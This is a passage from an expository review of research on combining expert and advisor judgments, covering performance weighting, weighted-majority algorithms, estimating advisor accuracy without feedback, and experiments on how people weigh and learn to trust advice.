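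Cooke objects that leaving out one question is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads, another says 20%, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, so the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance when the missing answer is tails. Leaving out a head causes the same error in reverse. But the bias is greatest when the record is evenly balanced, as it is here. After seven heads and three tails, the first expert would keep nearly all the weight whichever toss was left out.

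Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are due to luck. They randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the panel members, 1,000 times per study. If no expert was consistently better than the others, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Chance would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that the experts may not really differ in about a fifth of the panels.

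This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better calibrated than others. It doesn't show that weighting experts by track record beats weighting them equally, because a real difference may be too small to estimate well from ten questions, as with the appraisers whose typical errors are $5,000 and $5,500. Cooke and colleagues conclude that it does show this, since shuffling leaves the equally weighted forecast unchanged.

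For single-figure estimates, most of the gain seems to come from combining experts' whole distributions, with or without performance weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200. The average of the experts' middle figures was 533, while the medians of their combined distributions were close to 200 under both equal and performance weighting. Across the studies, averaging middle figures typically produced 1.46 times the error of the equally weighted distribution and 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted one. Equal weighting's error was therefore only about 13% larger than performance weighting's, and even this may overstate the advantage of performance weighting, since the researchers apparently measured the errors on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

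Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same 49 studies in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*. They tried five measures of statistical accuracy, setting the weights with one measure and judging the result with another. Four of the five favored performance weighting. The result is therefore less likely to depend on Cooke's particular formula, but the analysis adds no new experts or questions.

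In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, a reply to Bolger and Rowe, Cooke (2015) complains that their evaluation didn't use the extensive public data on how experts perform. Those data are evidence against a general claim that performance weighting has no benefit. But Cooke is an author of all three analyses that favor his model, and they use overlapping data. Performance weighting also requires time, good test questions and a trained analyst, so giving the experts' distributions equal weight is a sensible default when a panel can't supply these.

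### Cutting an advisor's weight after each mistake

A decision-maker who faces a long series of yes-or-no questions and learns the correct answer after each one can adjust the advisors' weights along the way. In Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority method, every advisor starts with a weight of 1. The decision-maker chooses the answer whose supporters have more total weight, then multiplies the weight of every advisor who was wrong by a fixed fraction, such as one half.

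With halving, there is a limit on how many mistakes the decision-maker can make. Each time the decision-maker is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong answer. Halving that part leaves at most three quarters of the total. With n advisors, the total after M mistakes is therefore at most n × (3/4)^M. An advisor who has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total. Solving for M gives

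M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

This is true for every advisor, including the best. If the best of 16 advisors makes ten mistakes, the decision-maker makes at most 33. The proof requires no assumptions about independence or how the questions arise, so the limit holds even if the advisors conspire.

However, the guarantee is only relative to the best advisor and can be very weak. If the best advisor is wrong 40% of the time, it limits the decision-maker's long-run error rate only to 96%. A coin toss has a better guarantee whenever the best advisor is wrong more than about 21% of the time.

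The limit on mistakes is lower if the decision-maker reduces weights more gently and chooses answers at random, giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the weight. Suppose the best of 16 advisors makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 questions. Halving an advisor's weight after each of its mistakes limits the decision-maker to 250 mistakes. If the decision-maker chooses at random and cuts the weight by one sixth instead, the expected number is at most 133.

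The method also isn't guaranteed to do better than the best advisor, though doing so is often the main reason for consulting several. Suppose three independent advisors are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time. A simple majority is right 82.6% of the time. After 100 questions, the weaker advisors will typically have made ten more mistakes each than the best one, so halving an advisor's weight after each mistake will have left each of them with about a thousandth of the best one's weight. The decision-maker then follows the best advisor and is right 80% of the time. The method is most useful when some advisors may be very bad or their errors may be related in unknown ways.

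### Judging advisors without an answer key

Often nobody can measure how accurate the advisors are. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice who can't judge a dispute directly can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, whether other experts agree with them, how third parties such as universities or professional bodies rate the two experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

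Most of these can mislead. A novice may be able to see which expert answers objections more readily, but quick answers may only show debating skill. Agreement among other experts adds little if they all learned their view from the same teacher. Experts can also misjudge each other. In the few classical-model studies in which panel members rated one another, the ratings correlated negatively with the members' scores. Goldman was most hopeful about track records, because a novice can sometimes check afterward a claim that only an expert could make in advance. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted.

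If several advisors have answered the same questions, their pattern of agreement also contains some evidence. Suppose they err independently and are equally accurate whichever answer is true. Let p₁ be the first advisor's accuracy and a₁₂ the share of questions on which the first two advisors agree. Then 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), and with three advisors

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

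The expert is right 90% of the time, and two of the colleagues are each right 70% of the time. The expert agrees with each of these colleagues on 66% of questions, and the two colleagues agree with each other on 58%. The formula gives 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64 for the expert, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. We can calculate this without knowing any of the correct answers, provided we know that the advisors do better than chance.

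Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method in 1979, for doctors who assess the same patients. The analyst starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each advisor's error rates as if those answers were correct, then uses these rates to weigh the advisors and revise the answers. The analyst repeats both steps until the results barely change. The method can estimate separate error rates for each possible answer, so it can account for an advisor who raises many false alarms but never misses a real problem.

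These estimates need a lot of data. With 100 questions, the colleagues' agreement rate of 58% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The formula would put the expert's accuracy at 81% if chance raised that rate to 63%, and at an impossible figure above 100% if chance lowered it to 53%.

Shared errors are a worse problem, because more data doesn't remove them. Suppose the two colleagues copy all their answers from the same memo, which is right 70% of the time. They always agree with each other and still agree with the expert 66% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for the colleagues and 66% for the expert.

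Another approach is to ask each advisor to predict what the others will say. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because it is the state's best-known city, and they expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but also expect most people to say yes. If 65% say yes and the average prediction is 75%, "no" is more popular than the group expected. Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing this "surprisingly popular" answer. They proved that such predictions can identify the truth in a large enough group, under certain assumptions about what the members know.

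*Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) shows that much less is possible with only two experts. In its example, one marketing expert recommends launching a product now and puts the chance that the other will agree at 40%. The other recommends a delay and puts the chance that the first will recommend launching at 20%. One rule is to follow the expert whose prediction was closer to what the other said, in this case the first.

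Each rule is judged by its worst-case gap, which is how much less often it can be right than someone who sees both experts' evidence and knows how that evidence relates to the truth. If the experts' errors may be related in any way, no rule can guarantee a gap of less than 50 percentage points, and always following the same expert does as well as any other rule. If the experts err independently, following the better predictor reduces the worst-case gap for rules without randomness from 50 points to 33.

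Tossing a coin whenever the experts disagree does even better, with a worst-case gap of 25 points, and no use of the predictions can improve on that. If the two experts are also equally good and always make different recommendations when their evidence differs, predictions help a decision-maker who is willing to randomize, but they reduce the worst-case gap only from 17.2 points to 16.7. These figures describe the worst case, and following the better predictor could still do well on ordinary questions.

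## How people weigh advisors of visibly different quality

In many experiments, the experimenter tells participants which advisor is better or makes it easy to see. If participants still weigh the advice badly, they must be misusing what they know.

Budescu, Rantilla and colleagues (2003), in *The effects of asymmetry among advisors on the aggregation of their opinions*, gave participants several advisors' forecasts of how likely an event was. Some advisors had seen more of the relevant cues than others, and some had more accurate past forecasts. In two experiments, the participants' final estimates behaved like weighted averages of the forecasts, with weights that depended on both differences. When advisors have separate evidence, the final estimate should sometimes be higher than every forecast, but even a sensibly weighted average can't be.

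Budescu and colleagues also found that people are more confident in the combined forecast when the advisors are unequal. This makes sense if people rely more on the better advisor. With the best weights, combining the estimates of the earlier appraisers, whose typical errors were $5,000 and $10,000, gives a typical error of $4,470. For two equally good appraisers with the same average error variance, it would be $5,590. Budescu (2010), in *Confidence in Aggregation of Opinions from Multiple Sources*, explains such results with a model in which people average the opinions and feel less confident the more variable they think the average is.

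### How much weight people give

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 results from 53 articles, covering 17,296 people in 129 separate groups. On average, people moved 39% of the way toward the advice (95% confidence interval 37% to 42%).

When the researchers tested several factors together, only what people had heard about the advisor's quality still predicted how much weight they gave the advice. Participants' age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference, although very few of the studies included children or people over 65.

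The last column of the table shows how large the advisor's typical error would have to be, compared with the participant's own, for the average weight to be right. This assumes that their errors are independent and unbiased.

| Advisor's apparent quality | Average weight of advice | Weight after adjusting for missing studies | Advisor's error that would justify the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
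| Low | 0.32 | 0.29 | 1.46 times one's own |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.30 times one's own |
| High | 0.48 | 0.41 | 1.04 times one's own |

People treat an apparent expert as slightly worse than themselves and distinguish surprisingly little between advisors. Bailey and colleagues suggest that people treat an average advisor much like a poor one because they worry more about receiving bad advice than about missing good advice. The gap between the two was small, though, and only just statistically significant in the analysis with several factors.

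The true weights may be even lower. Results with low weights seem to be missing from the published studies, and researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average. Bailey and colleagues could classify the advisors' actual accuracy for only 35% of the results, so the meta-analysis shows how people respond to a description of an advisor, but not how much weight the advice deserved.

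How far people move toward advice also depends on the type of question. When the advisor was described neutrally, people moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones, such as stock forecasts and ratings of services.

An average weight of 0.39 on advice may do little harm. Suppose you and an equally good advisor each value houses with a typical error of $10,000. If you always move 39% of the way toward the advice, your typical error falls to $7,240, close to the $7,070 from a simple average. But if you adopt the advice completely 39% of the time and ignore it otherwise, your average weight is the same and your typical error stays at $10,000, unless you can tell which estimate is better.

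Many people tend to choose between their own opinion and the advice rather than combine the two. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, cite laboratory studies in which participants ignored the advice completely 25% to 60% of the time and adopted it completely 2% to 13% of the time.

Underweighting advice reduces accuracy more when the advisor is clearly better. If the advisor's typical error is only $5,000 and you give the advice a weight of 0.48, the average weight people give apparent experts, your typical error is $5,730. The best weight would reduce it to $4,470, and copying the advisor would reduce it to $5,000.

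### Seven advisors and a benchmark

Researchers need to know the best possible answer to each question to measure how much accuracy people lose. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, calculated those answers for 89 people in two experiments.

Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second. Some dots moved in the same direction and the rest appeared at random. Participants marked the direction they had seen and estimated the chance that their answer was accurate, meaning within 10 degrees of the correct direction. They then saw an advisor's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct direction. They did this 54 times with each of seven advisors, which they knew were artificial, and earned more money for accurate answers.

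The researchers designed each advisor to match or differ from the participant. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and one was 20 points less accurate. Two others were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident on average and the other was 20 points less confident. Another two differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The last matched the participant in every respect.

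For comparison, a Bayesian model received the same information as the participant. It initially treated every level of skill as equally likely, then used the feedback to estimate the participant's and advisor's accuracy and confidence, and how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. On each trial, it combined these estimates with both answers and both confidence ratings to find the most probable direction.

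The 46 people in the first experiment had to learn about the advisors from feedback. Their average weight of advice was 0.36, but about 0.5 would have been right because the advisors were on average as accurate as the participants. Advice still raised the participants' accuracy from 42% to 51%, and no advisor, not even the least accurate, made them significantly worse.

The table shows how many percentage points less accurate the participants' final answers were than the model's.

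| Advisor, compared with the participant | Shortfall when people learned from feedback | Shortfall when the researchers also described the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 12 | 10 |
| Confidence closely tracks accuracy | 8 | 6 |
| The same in every respect | 4 | 4 |
| Less confident | 4 | not significant |
| More confident | 3 (not significant) | not significant |
| Less accurate | 1 (not significant) | not significant |
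| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | 0 | not significant |

People in the first experiment fell furthest short of the best use of advice when they had the more accurate advisor. That advisor raised their accuracy by 16 points, but the best use of the advice would have raised it by 28. They ended up 6 points less accurate than the advisor, so they would have done better to copy every answer. The model, which made the best use of the advice, was 6 points more accurate than the advisor, which means the participants' own answers still contained useful information.

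Participants gave more weight to more accurate advisors, but not nearly enough. Other things being equal, a 20-point advantage in accuracy raised the participants' weight by about 0.06 and the model's by about 0.17. A 20-point advantage in average confidence, which did not predict accuracy, also raised the participants' weight by about 0.06.

From one trial to the next, participants responded to changes in their own confidence nearly as much as the model did, but much too little to changes in the advisor's. When an advisor was unusually sure of an answer, they often moved too little toward it.

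These mistakes could have come from misjudging the advisors. Participants recognized that the more accurate advisor was better than they were, but estimated the gap at about 10 points instead of 20. They also could not reliably tell which advisor's confidence was informative.

In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty. Before meeting each advisor, 43 new participants saw the advisor's accuracy and average confidence, a chart of its confidence on right and wrong answers, and the same facts about themselves. This information made surprisingly little difference. Their average weight of advice was 0.35, and their accuracy rose from 43% to 53%. They responded somewhat better when an advisor was more confident than they were, but overall their weights were not significantly closer to the model's.

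Participants varied widely around these averages. The third whose weights were closest to the model's gained 13 points of accuracy from advice. The third furthest from it gained 2 points or less with most advisors and lost 4 with the less accurate one. Some of this difference is inevitable, because the model's weights maximize accuracy. But people whose confidence tracked their own accuracy well also used advice better, even after the researchers controlled for their skill at the task.

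The model is a demanding standard because it can easily combine four numbers and a long history, which people had to do in their heads. But copying the more accurate advisor requires no calculation. The researchers had told the second group that this advisor was 20 points better than they were, yet the group's final answers were still 4 points less accurate than the advisor's.

### Why people favor their own opinions

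This egocentric discounting has several explanations. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger argue that people know why they hold their own opinions but usually hear only an advisor's conclusion, so their own opinions seem better supported.

Yaniv's finding that people who know more about a subject discount advice more fits this account, but it isn't strong evidence for it. These people should discount advice more, since their own estimates are better. Løhre and Halkjelsvik note that Soll and Mannes tested the account in 2011 and did not find support for it. The account is also hard to reconcile with the dots experiments. People who have glimpsed dots for half a second can't have many reasons for their answer, and knowing the advisor's record should make up for not hearing the advisor's reasons.

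Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first answer and adjust it too little. Researchers can test this by preventing people from forming a first answer. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people without a prior opinion used advice better than people who had one, but felt less confident. This result supports anchoring, but it also fits the access account, because people who haven't formed an opinion have no reasons of their own to favor one.

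People also give advice less weight the further it is from their first estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reviews this evidence, including signs that people with several advisors drop the most distant opinions and average the rest. Anchoring could produce this pattern if people stop adjusting after a certain distance. People might also dismiss distant advice as implausible, which is sometimes reasonable but can lead them to ignore the advice they most need.

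Anchoring on a number can't be the whole explanation if a change of perspective reduces the problem. In *When guessing what another person would say is better than giving your own opinion*, participants gave their own opinions and then saw those of several advisors. Some then gave their own best estimate, while others answered from another person's perspective. Those who took the other perspective were more accurate, even though they had also already formed an opinion that could act as an anchor.

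Zonca and colleagues provide strong evidence that people discount advice mainly for reasons other than thinking they are better than their advisors. Participants in their first experiment overrated themselves and their advisors about equally. They estimated their own accuracy at 55% and the advisors' at 56%, when the actual figures were 46% and 45%. Participants in the second experiment gave too little weight even to an advisor they knew was better.

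Overconfidence still seems to play some part. Participants in the first experiment were 69% confident on average in answers that were right 46% of the time, and across both experiments, more overconfident participants discounted advice slightly more. Someone can accept that an advisor is generally better and still feel sure they saw the dots correctly this time.

Finally, discounting advice may be a sensible habit that looks foolish only in a laboratory. In a 2011 comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, Hugo Mercier argued that favoring one's own beliefs over what others say makes evolutionary sense. Real advisors may have their own interests, and several who agree may have learned their view from the same source. People who have learned to be careful with such advisors may stay careful in an experiment.

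This could explain where the habit comes from, but the habit persisted in Zonca and colleagues' study, where it no longer helped because the advisors had no interests of their own and participants saw the correct answer after every trial. People are not always cautious, however. In an experiment described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), participants followed financial advisors more than the advisors' accuracy warranted.

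Anchoring is the most useful of these explanations because it accounts for both the low average weight people give advice and how little that weight changes between good and bad advisors. Zonca and colleagues compare this small change to anchoring, and suggest that people find it hard to use their general knowledge of an advisor to decide how much weight to give a particular answer.

If anchoring is the cause, hearing the advice before forming an opinion may help you use it better when there are several advisors, and your own estimate would add little to their average anyway. With only one advisor, you would lose half the information by not making your own estimate. In the example of two equally good house valuers, relying on the advisor alone leaves a typical error of $10,000, while forming your own estimate and then giving the advice too little weight leaves $7,240.

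### When the stakes are high

Laboratory participants usually earn very little for being right, so they may not bother to use advice well. Løhre and Halkjelsvik looked for discounting where much more money was at stake, in five seasons of the Norwegian game show *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1").

Contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours, and won a round if they came closer to the truth than the average viewer estimate. They could ask friends and family, celebrities, or viewers from their hometown for an estimate, using each source once. The prize could reach 100,000 kroner, about $10,000, and the average amount at stake in the last round was about a month's salary.

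The 49 contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58, significantly more than 0.5. They adopted it completely 22% of the time and ignored it completely 12% of the time. They also saved it for the rounds that mattered most. In the last four seasons, no contestant asked for advice in the first round, but 85% did in each of the last two rounds.

High stakes may have led contestants to give advice more weight, but the evidence for this is weak. In the final round, contestants playing for more money gave advice no more weight than those playing for less. But that comparison included only 39 contestants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

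The show differed from a laboratory in other ways that could explain the result. Contestants were on television, often with their advisors in the studio, and may not have wanted to look ungrateful or take all the blame for a mistake. The advisors usually explained their estimates. The questions were very hard, and Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite an earlier laboratory study in which people gave advice a weight of about 0.4 on easy questions and just over 0.5 on hard ones.

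Even a weight of 0.58 may be too low, because each source of advice was a group. A contestant who counted everyone equally would give two or three friends a combined weight of 0.67 or 0.75. The same contestant would give a hometown average based on hundreds of people a weight close to 1, but the contestants gave their hometowns only 0.61.

These figures would be right only if everyone erred independently, but on this show the contestant and the advisors were both too high or both too low in 117 of 147 cases. As a result, the advice hardly improved the estimates. The average error was 22% of the answer scale, and it would have been between 21% and 22% if contestants had always ignored the advice, always adopted it or always taken the midpoint.

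Løhre and Halkjelsvik's results show that people don't always discount advice, but the results can't show that money is the reason. Charging a fee for the advice might also change how much weight people give it, but that is a separate question from how much they can win.

### What people learn from advice

Most studies measure how much advice improves the answer to the question at hand. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, asked whether advice also improves the answers people give to later questions before hearing any advice on them.

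In the first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. After ten practice questions without advice, some received another student's estimate on each of the next 20 questions. The average error of these students' initial estimates fell from about 63% of the true distance to 47%. Students who received no advice did not improve.

Moving toward the advice on each question reduced the error by only another 5 percentage points. In their final estimates, students with advice had an average error 28 points lower than students without it, so Schultze and colleagues attribute about 83% of the benefit to learning. Measured against the students' own performance on the practice questions, learning's share is about three quarters.

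The second experiment tested whether the advisor's quality matters. Students estimated the weights of objects such as a hammer and an umbrella. Some had an advisor who had ranked first, 31st or last among 61 people in an earlier test, and they knew the advisor's rank. The errors in the table are averages, expressed as percentages of the true weight.

| Advisor | Advisor's error | Students' guess at the advisor's error | Error of students' first estimates | Error of their final estimates |
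|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 33% | 23% | 84% | 62% |
| Ranked 31st | 150% | 44% | 120% | 115% |
| Ranked last | 523% | 134% | 235% | 248% |
| None | – | – | 199% | 201% |

Students learned from the good and middling advisors, and the worst one did them no significant harm. But the students greatly underestimated the differences between advisors. The best advisor's error was less than a quarter of the middling one's, but the students' guesses at these two errors did not differ significantly. Even students who knew they had the best of 61 advisors ended with almost twice that advisor's error, though they could have matched it by copying the advisor.

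In the third experiment, 160 students estimated distances with help from either the best or the worst of 76 advisors. Half of the students knew their advisor's rank. With the best advisor, the average error of their first estimates fell from about 62% to 34%, and knowing the rank made no significant difference. With the worst advisor, their first estimates did not change significantly, perhaps because the students could tell that the advisor's estimates were implausible.

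Schultze and colleagues think advice mainly teaches people the right general range. For example, someone whose estimates are usually well above the advisor's starts giving lower ones. This helps most when people begin with very large errors, as these students did. The researchers expect less learning when the person and the advisor already understand the task equally well.

This learning also means that weight of advice can understate an advisor's influence. Suppose a student would once have guessed 3,000 kilometers for a certain distance, but guesses 2,200 after ten rounds of advice. If the advisor then says 2,000 and the student doesn't change the guess, the weight of advice is zero, even though the advisor has already lowered the guess by 800 kilometers. The student's estimates are also less independent of the advisor's than they were at the start, so averaging the two will cancel fewer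 errors.

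## How people learn whom to trust

People often have to judge advisors by their own experience of them. Sometimes they later learn whether the advice was right, as with a weather forecast. With a second medical opinion or political commentary, they may never find out, and then they have little to compare the advice with except their own opinion.

### Counting hits and misses

When the correct answers become known, a decision-maker can simply count. Someone who at first considers every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely should, by Bayes' rule, estimate an advisor's accuracy after h right answers and m wrong ones as

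(h + 1) / (h + m + 2)

With the earlier correction for short records, an advisor who gets eight out of ten questions right has an estimated accuracy of 9/12, or 75%.

Psychologists often describe learning with an error-driven rule instead, which requires no memory of the whole record:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the learning rate α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the estimate starts at 50% and α is 0.1, a right answer raises it to 55% and a wrong one lowers it to 45%. Counting uses the same formula, but its learning rate shrinks from 1/3 for the first answer to 1/12 for the tenth.

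A fixed learning rate gives recent answers more influence. With α at 0.1, eight right answers followed by two wrong ones give an estimate of 64%, while the reverse order gives 74%. Counting gives 75% either way. The fixed rate is better if the advisor's accuracy may have changed. If accuracy is constant, the fixed rate wastes information, because in the long run its estimate is no more precise than a count of 19 answers.

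A more flexible learner also estimates how quickly the advisor is changing. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (2014) fits a model of such a learner to data from a game in which some advisors tried to mislead the players. One player's advisor was helpful in the first half and misleading in the second, and the player adapted to the switch. Another player, whose advisor misled throughout, relied almost entirely on a separate cue.

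People often say that trust is easier to lose than to regain. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the proportion of colors in a display, saw a recommendation and then revised their estimates. When the researchers temporarily made the recommendations less accurate, participants gave them markedly less weight. The weight rose again after the researchers restored the accuracy, but not to its original level.

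Simply counting an advisor's right and wrong answers could produce this result. Suppose an advisor is right 90% of the time for 20 questions, 50% for the next 20, and 90% for 20 more. Someone who counts will estimate the advisor's accuracy at 86%, then 69%, then 76%. Someone with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 will have nearly forgotten the bad spell by the end and will return to about 86%. So when trust recovers only partly, people may just be remembering the whole record. To show that they hold a grudge, an experiment would have to show that wrong answers lower their trust more than Bayesian updating would.

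Even when people can see how often an advisor is right, they don't judge the advisor by that alone. In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013) had participants judge the ability of people and algorithms by watching their predictions. When a prediction matched what the participant would probably have said, participants gave people more credit than algorithms for being right and blamed them less for being wrong. It can make sense to blame an advisor less for a mistake you would also have made, since the question may have been hard, but also to give less credit for a correct answer you would also have given, since the question may have been easy. Neither reason justifies treating people more favorably than algorithms.

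### What agreement reveals

Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that the answer to a question is A rather than B. An advisor is equally likely to be perfect or to answer by tossing a coin, and you will never learn the correct answer. As far as you know, a perfect advisor has an 80% chance of saying A, and a coin-flipper has a 50% chance. Hearing "A" multiplies the odds that the advisor is perfect by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which raises the probability from 50% to 62%. Hearing "B" multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which lowers the probability from 50% to 29%.

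So it is rational to trust people more when they agree with you, even though this looks circular. The surer you are of your own view, the more their agreement should raise your trust. If you gave A only a 60% chance, the two figures would be 55% and 44%. If you had no idea, you would learn nothing about the advisor from agreement.

Disagreement should also change your opinion on the question itself. In the example, hearing "B" lowers the probability of A from 80% to 57%. If you already trust the advisor, disagreement should mostly make you doubt your own answer rather than the advisor. If you had started out 90% sure that the advisor was perfect, hearing "B" would lower that figure only to 78%, but it would lower the probability of A from 80% to 17%.

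In an experiment in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, seventeen people dated historical events with help from two virtual advisors and received no feedback. The researcher told them that one advisor would always give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes mislead them, although the same procedure generated both advisors' answers. Even when participants rated advice as honest, they gave it more weight if it came from the first advisor (a weight of 0.67) than from the second (0.48). This difference is reasonable if they believed the researcher, since their own ratings of honesty could be wrong.

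Judging advisors by how often they agree with you works only if your confidence is justified. Suppose you are 80% sure of each answer but are right only 60% of the time. A perfect advisor will then agree with you on about 30 questions out of 50. You expected 40 agreements from a perfect advisor and 25 from a coin-flipper, so by Bayes' rule you will put the chance that this advisor is perfect at 1.4%.

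Shared errors make you trust an advisor too much. An advisor who has read the same newspaper as you and repeats your answers will seem 99% likely to be perfect after ten agreements, but has told you nothing new. More data won't correct this mistake, just as it won't correct statistical estimates of reliability based on agreement.

When you judge advisors by whether they agree with you, a wrong opinion also leads you to trust the wrong people. If you believe A and A is false, you will lose trust in every advisor who knows the truth and gain trust in anyone who guesses A. These misjudgments tend to average out over unrelated questions, provided you are right more often than not. But one false belief about, say, how inflation works can make you wrong on many economic questions. You will then come to trust people who share the belief, and their agreement will make you surer of it.

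In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) simulated this process with computer agents that answered 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, and updated their trust in one another by the error-driven rule. Half the agents leaned toward one answer and half toward the other, and the two groups were equally accurate on average. Agents that always learned the correct answers came to trust both groups equally. Agents that seldom or never learned them came to trust their own group more when the evidence on each question was weak.

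In a simulation without such leanings, agents did trust more accurate advisors more, even without feedback. But the least accurate agents could hardly tell good advisors from bad ones. Someone who is right 55% of the time agrees with an 80% accurate advisor on 53% of questions, and with a 60% accurate advisor on 51%.

Advisors can make agreement even less informative by telling people what they want to hear. *Do we advise as one likes?* (2025) compares several models of how advisors decide whether to side with the person they are advising. In the best-fitting model, advisors learn from whether that person accepts or rejects their advice. If advisors do learn this way, a client who tends to accept agreeable advice may be training them to agree.

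### Confidence as a substitute for feedback

The simplest way to judge advisors by how often they agree with you is to count each agreement as a hit and each disagreement as a miss. This underestimates the accuracy of every independent advisor who does better than chance, unless you are always right. It also can't show that an advisor is more accurate than you, because even a perfect advisor agrees with you only as often as you are right.

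Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people also use their own confidence to judge advisors. If you are 80% sure and an advisor disagrees, there is a 20% chance that the advisor is right. If you are only 55% sure, the chance is 45%, so the disagreement should reduce your trust in the advisor much less. An advisor who nearly always agrees when you are sure, and often disagrees when you are guessing, may well be more accurate than you.

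They tested this idea in three experiments. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, said which box had more, and rated their confidence. Software adjusted the difficulty to keep them right about 71% of the time. Participants then heard a virtual advisor's answer and gave their own final answer. About half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

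In the first experiment, 46 people each had four advisors, two who were right 80% of the time and two who were right 60% of the time. In each equally accurate pair, one advisor was always right when she sounded sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Participants put more trust in the more accurate advisors and in those whose confidence was informative. Half the participants received feedback, which made no significant difference to either result, although with only 23 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Among those without feedback, the differences in rated trust fell just short of significance, but the more accurate advisors and those with informative confidence had more influence on participants' answers.

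A Bayesian would have ranked one of the 60% accurate advisors first, because her advice was the most informative of the four. Out of every ten questions, she sounded sure on five and got them all right, but she got four of the other five wrong. Someone who followed her advice when she sounded sure and did the opposite when she didn't would have been right 90% of the time. Participants generally trusted the 80% accurate advisors more.

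The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement by making the advisor's answer depend on whether the participant was right. Participants' first answers were right 70% of the time overall. The last two columns of the table show how likely a first answer was to be right once the advisor's answer was known.

| Advisor | Accuracy | Agreement with participant | Chance participant was right if advisor agreed | Chance if advisor disagreed |
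|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agreeing | 80% | 80% | 81% | 25% |
| Accurate, disagreeing | 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
| Inaccurate, agreeing | 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| Inaccurate, disagreeing | 60% | 60% | 75% | 63% |

The inaccurate but agreeing advisor shared the participants' mistakes, so her agreement should have made them very slightly less confident, and her disagreement more confident. Without feedback, however, participants' trust ratings depended on how often an advisor agreed with them, and her accuracy had no detectable effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but participants still gave higher ratings to advisors who agreed with them more often.

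More accurate advisors had somewhat more influence on the answers of participants without feedback, although these participants didn't rate them as more trustworthy. The participants' own confidence may explain this influence. Accurate advisors agreed with participants more often when the participants were right, and people tend to be more confident when they are right.

In the third experiment, all three advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often. They differed only in when they agreed with correct answers. The first advisor agreed with 80% of the correct answers participants were sure of and 60% of those they were unsure of. The second did the reverse, and the third agreed with 70% in both cases. Of the 48 people analyzed, those who got feedback trusted the second advisor most, which was the Bayesian choice because support is most useful when you are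 unsure. Those without feedback trusted the first advisor most, as the confidence theory predicts.

The evidence for the theory is not very strong. Participants without feedback significantly preferred the first advisor to the third, but did not significantly prefer the first to the second. They also trusted the third least, which the theory did not predict. Their mistake was also small, since by Pescetelli and Yeung's measure the best advisor was only about 8% more informative than the one they preferred.

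### Choosing between accurate and agreeable advisors

Trusting agreeable advisors does more damage if people also stop consulting the others. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine experiments, with 360 people in the analysis. Participants got to know two virtual advisors, then chose which one to hear from on each new question. Some did the dots task, usually with 60 questions to get to know each advisor. Others dated historical events, with 10 or 15 questions per advisor. The table shows how often participants chose the first advisor named in each row.

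| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% (not significant) | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% (not significant) |
| Agreeing over accurate | 46% (not significant) | 51% (not significant) | 17% |

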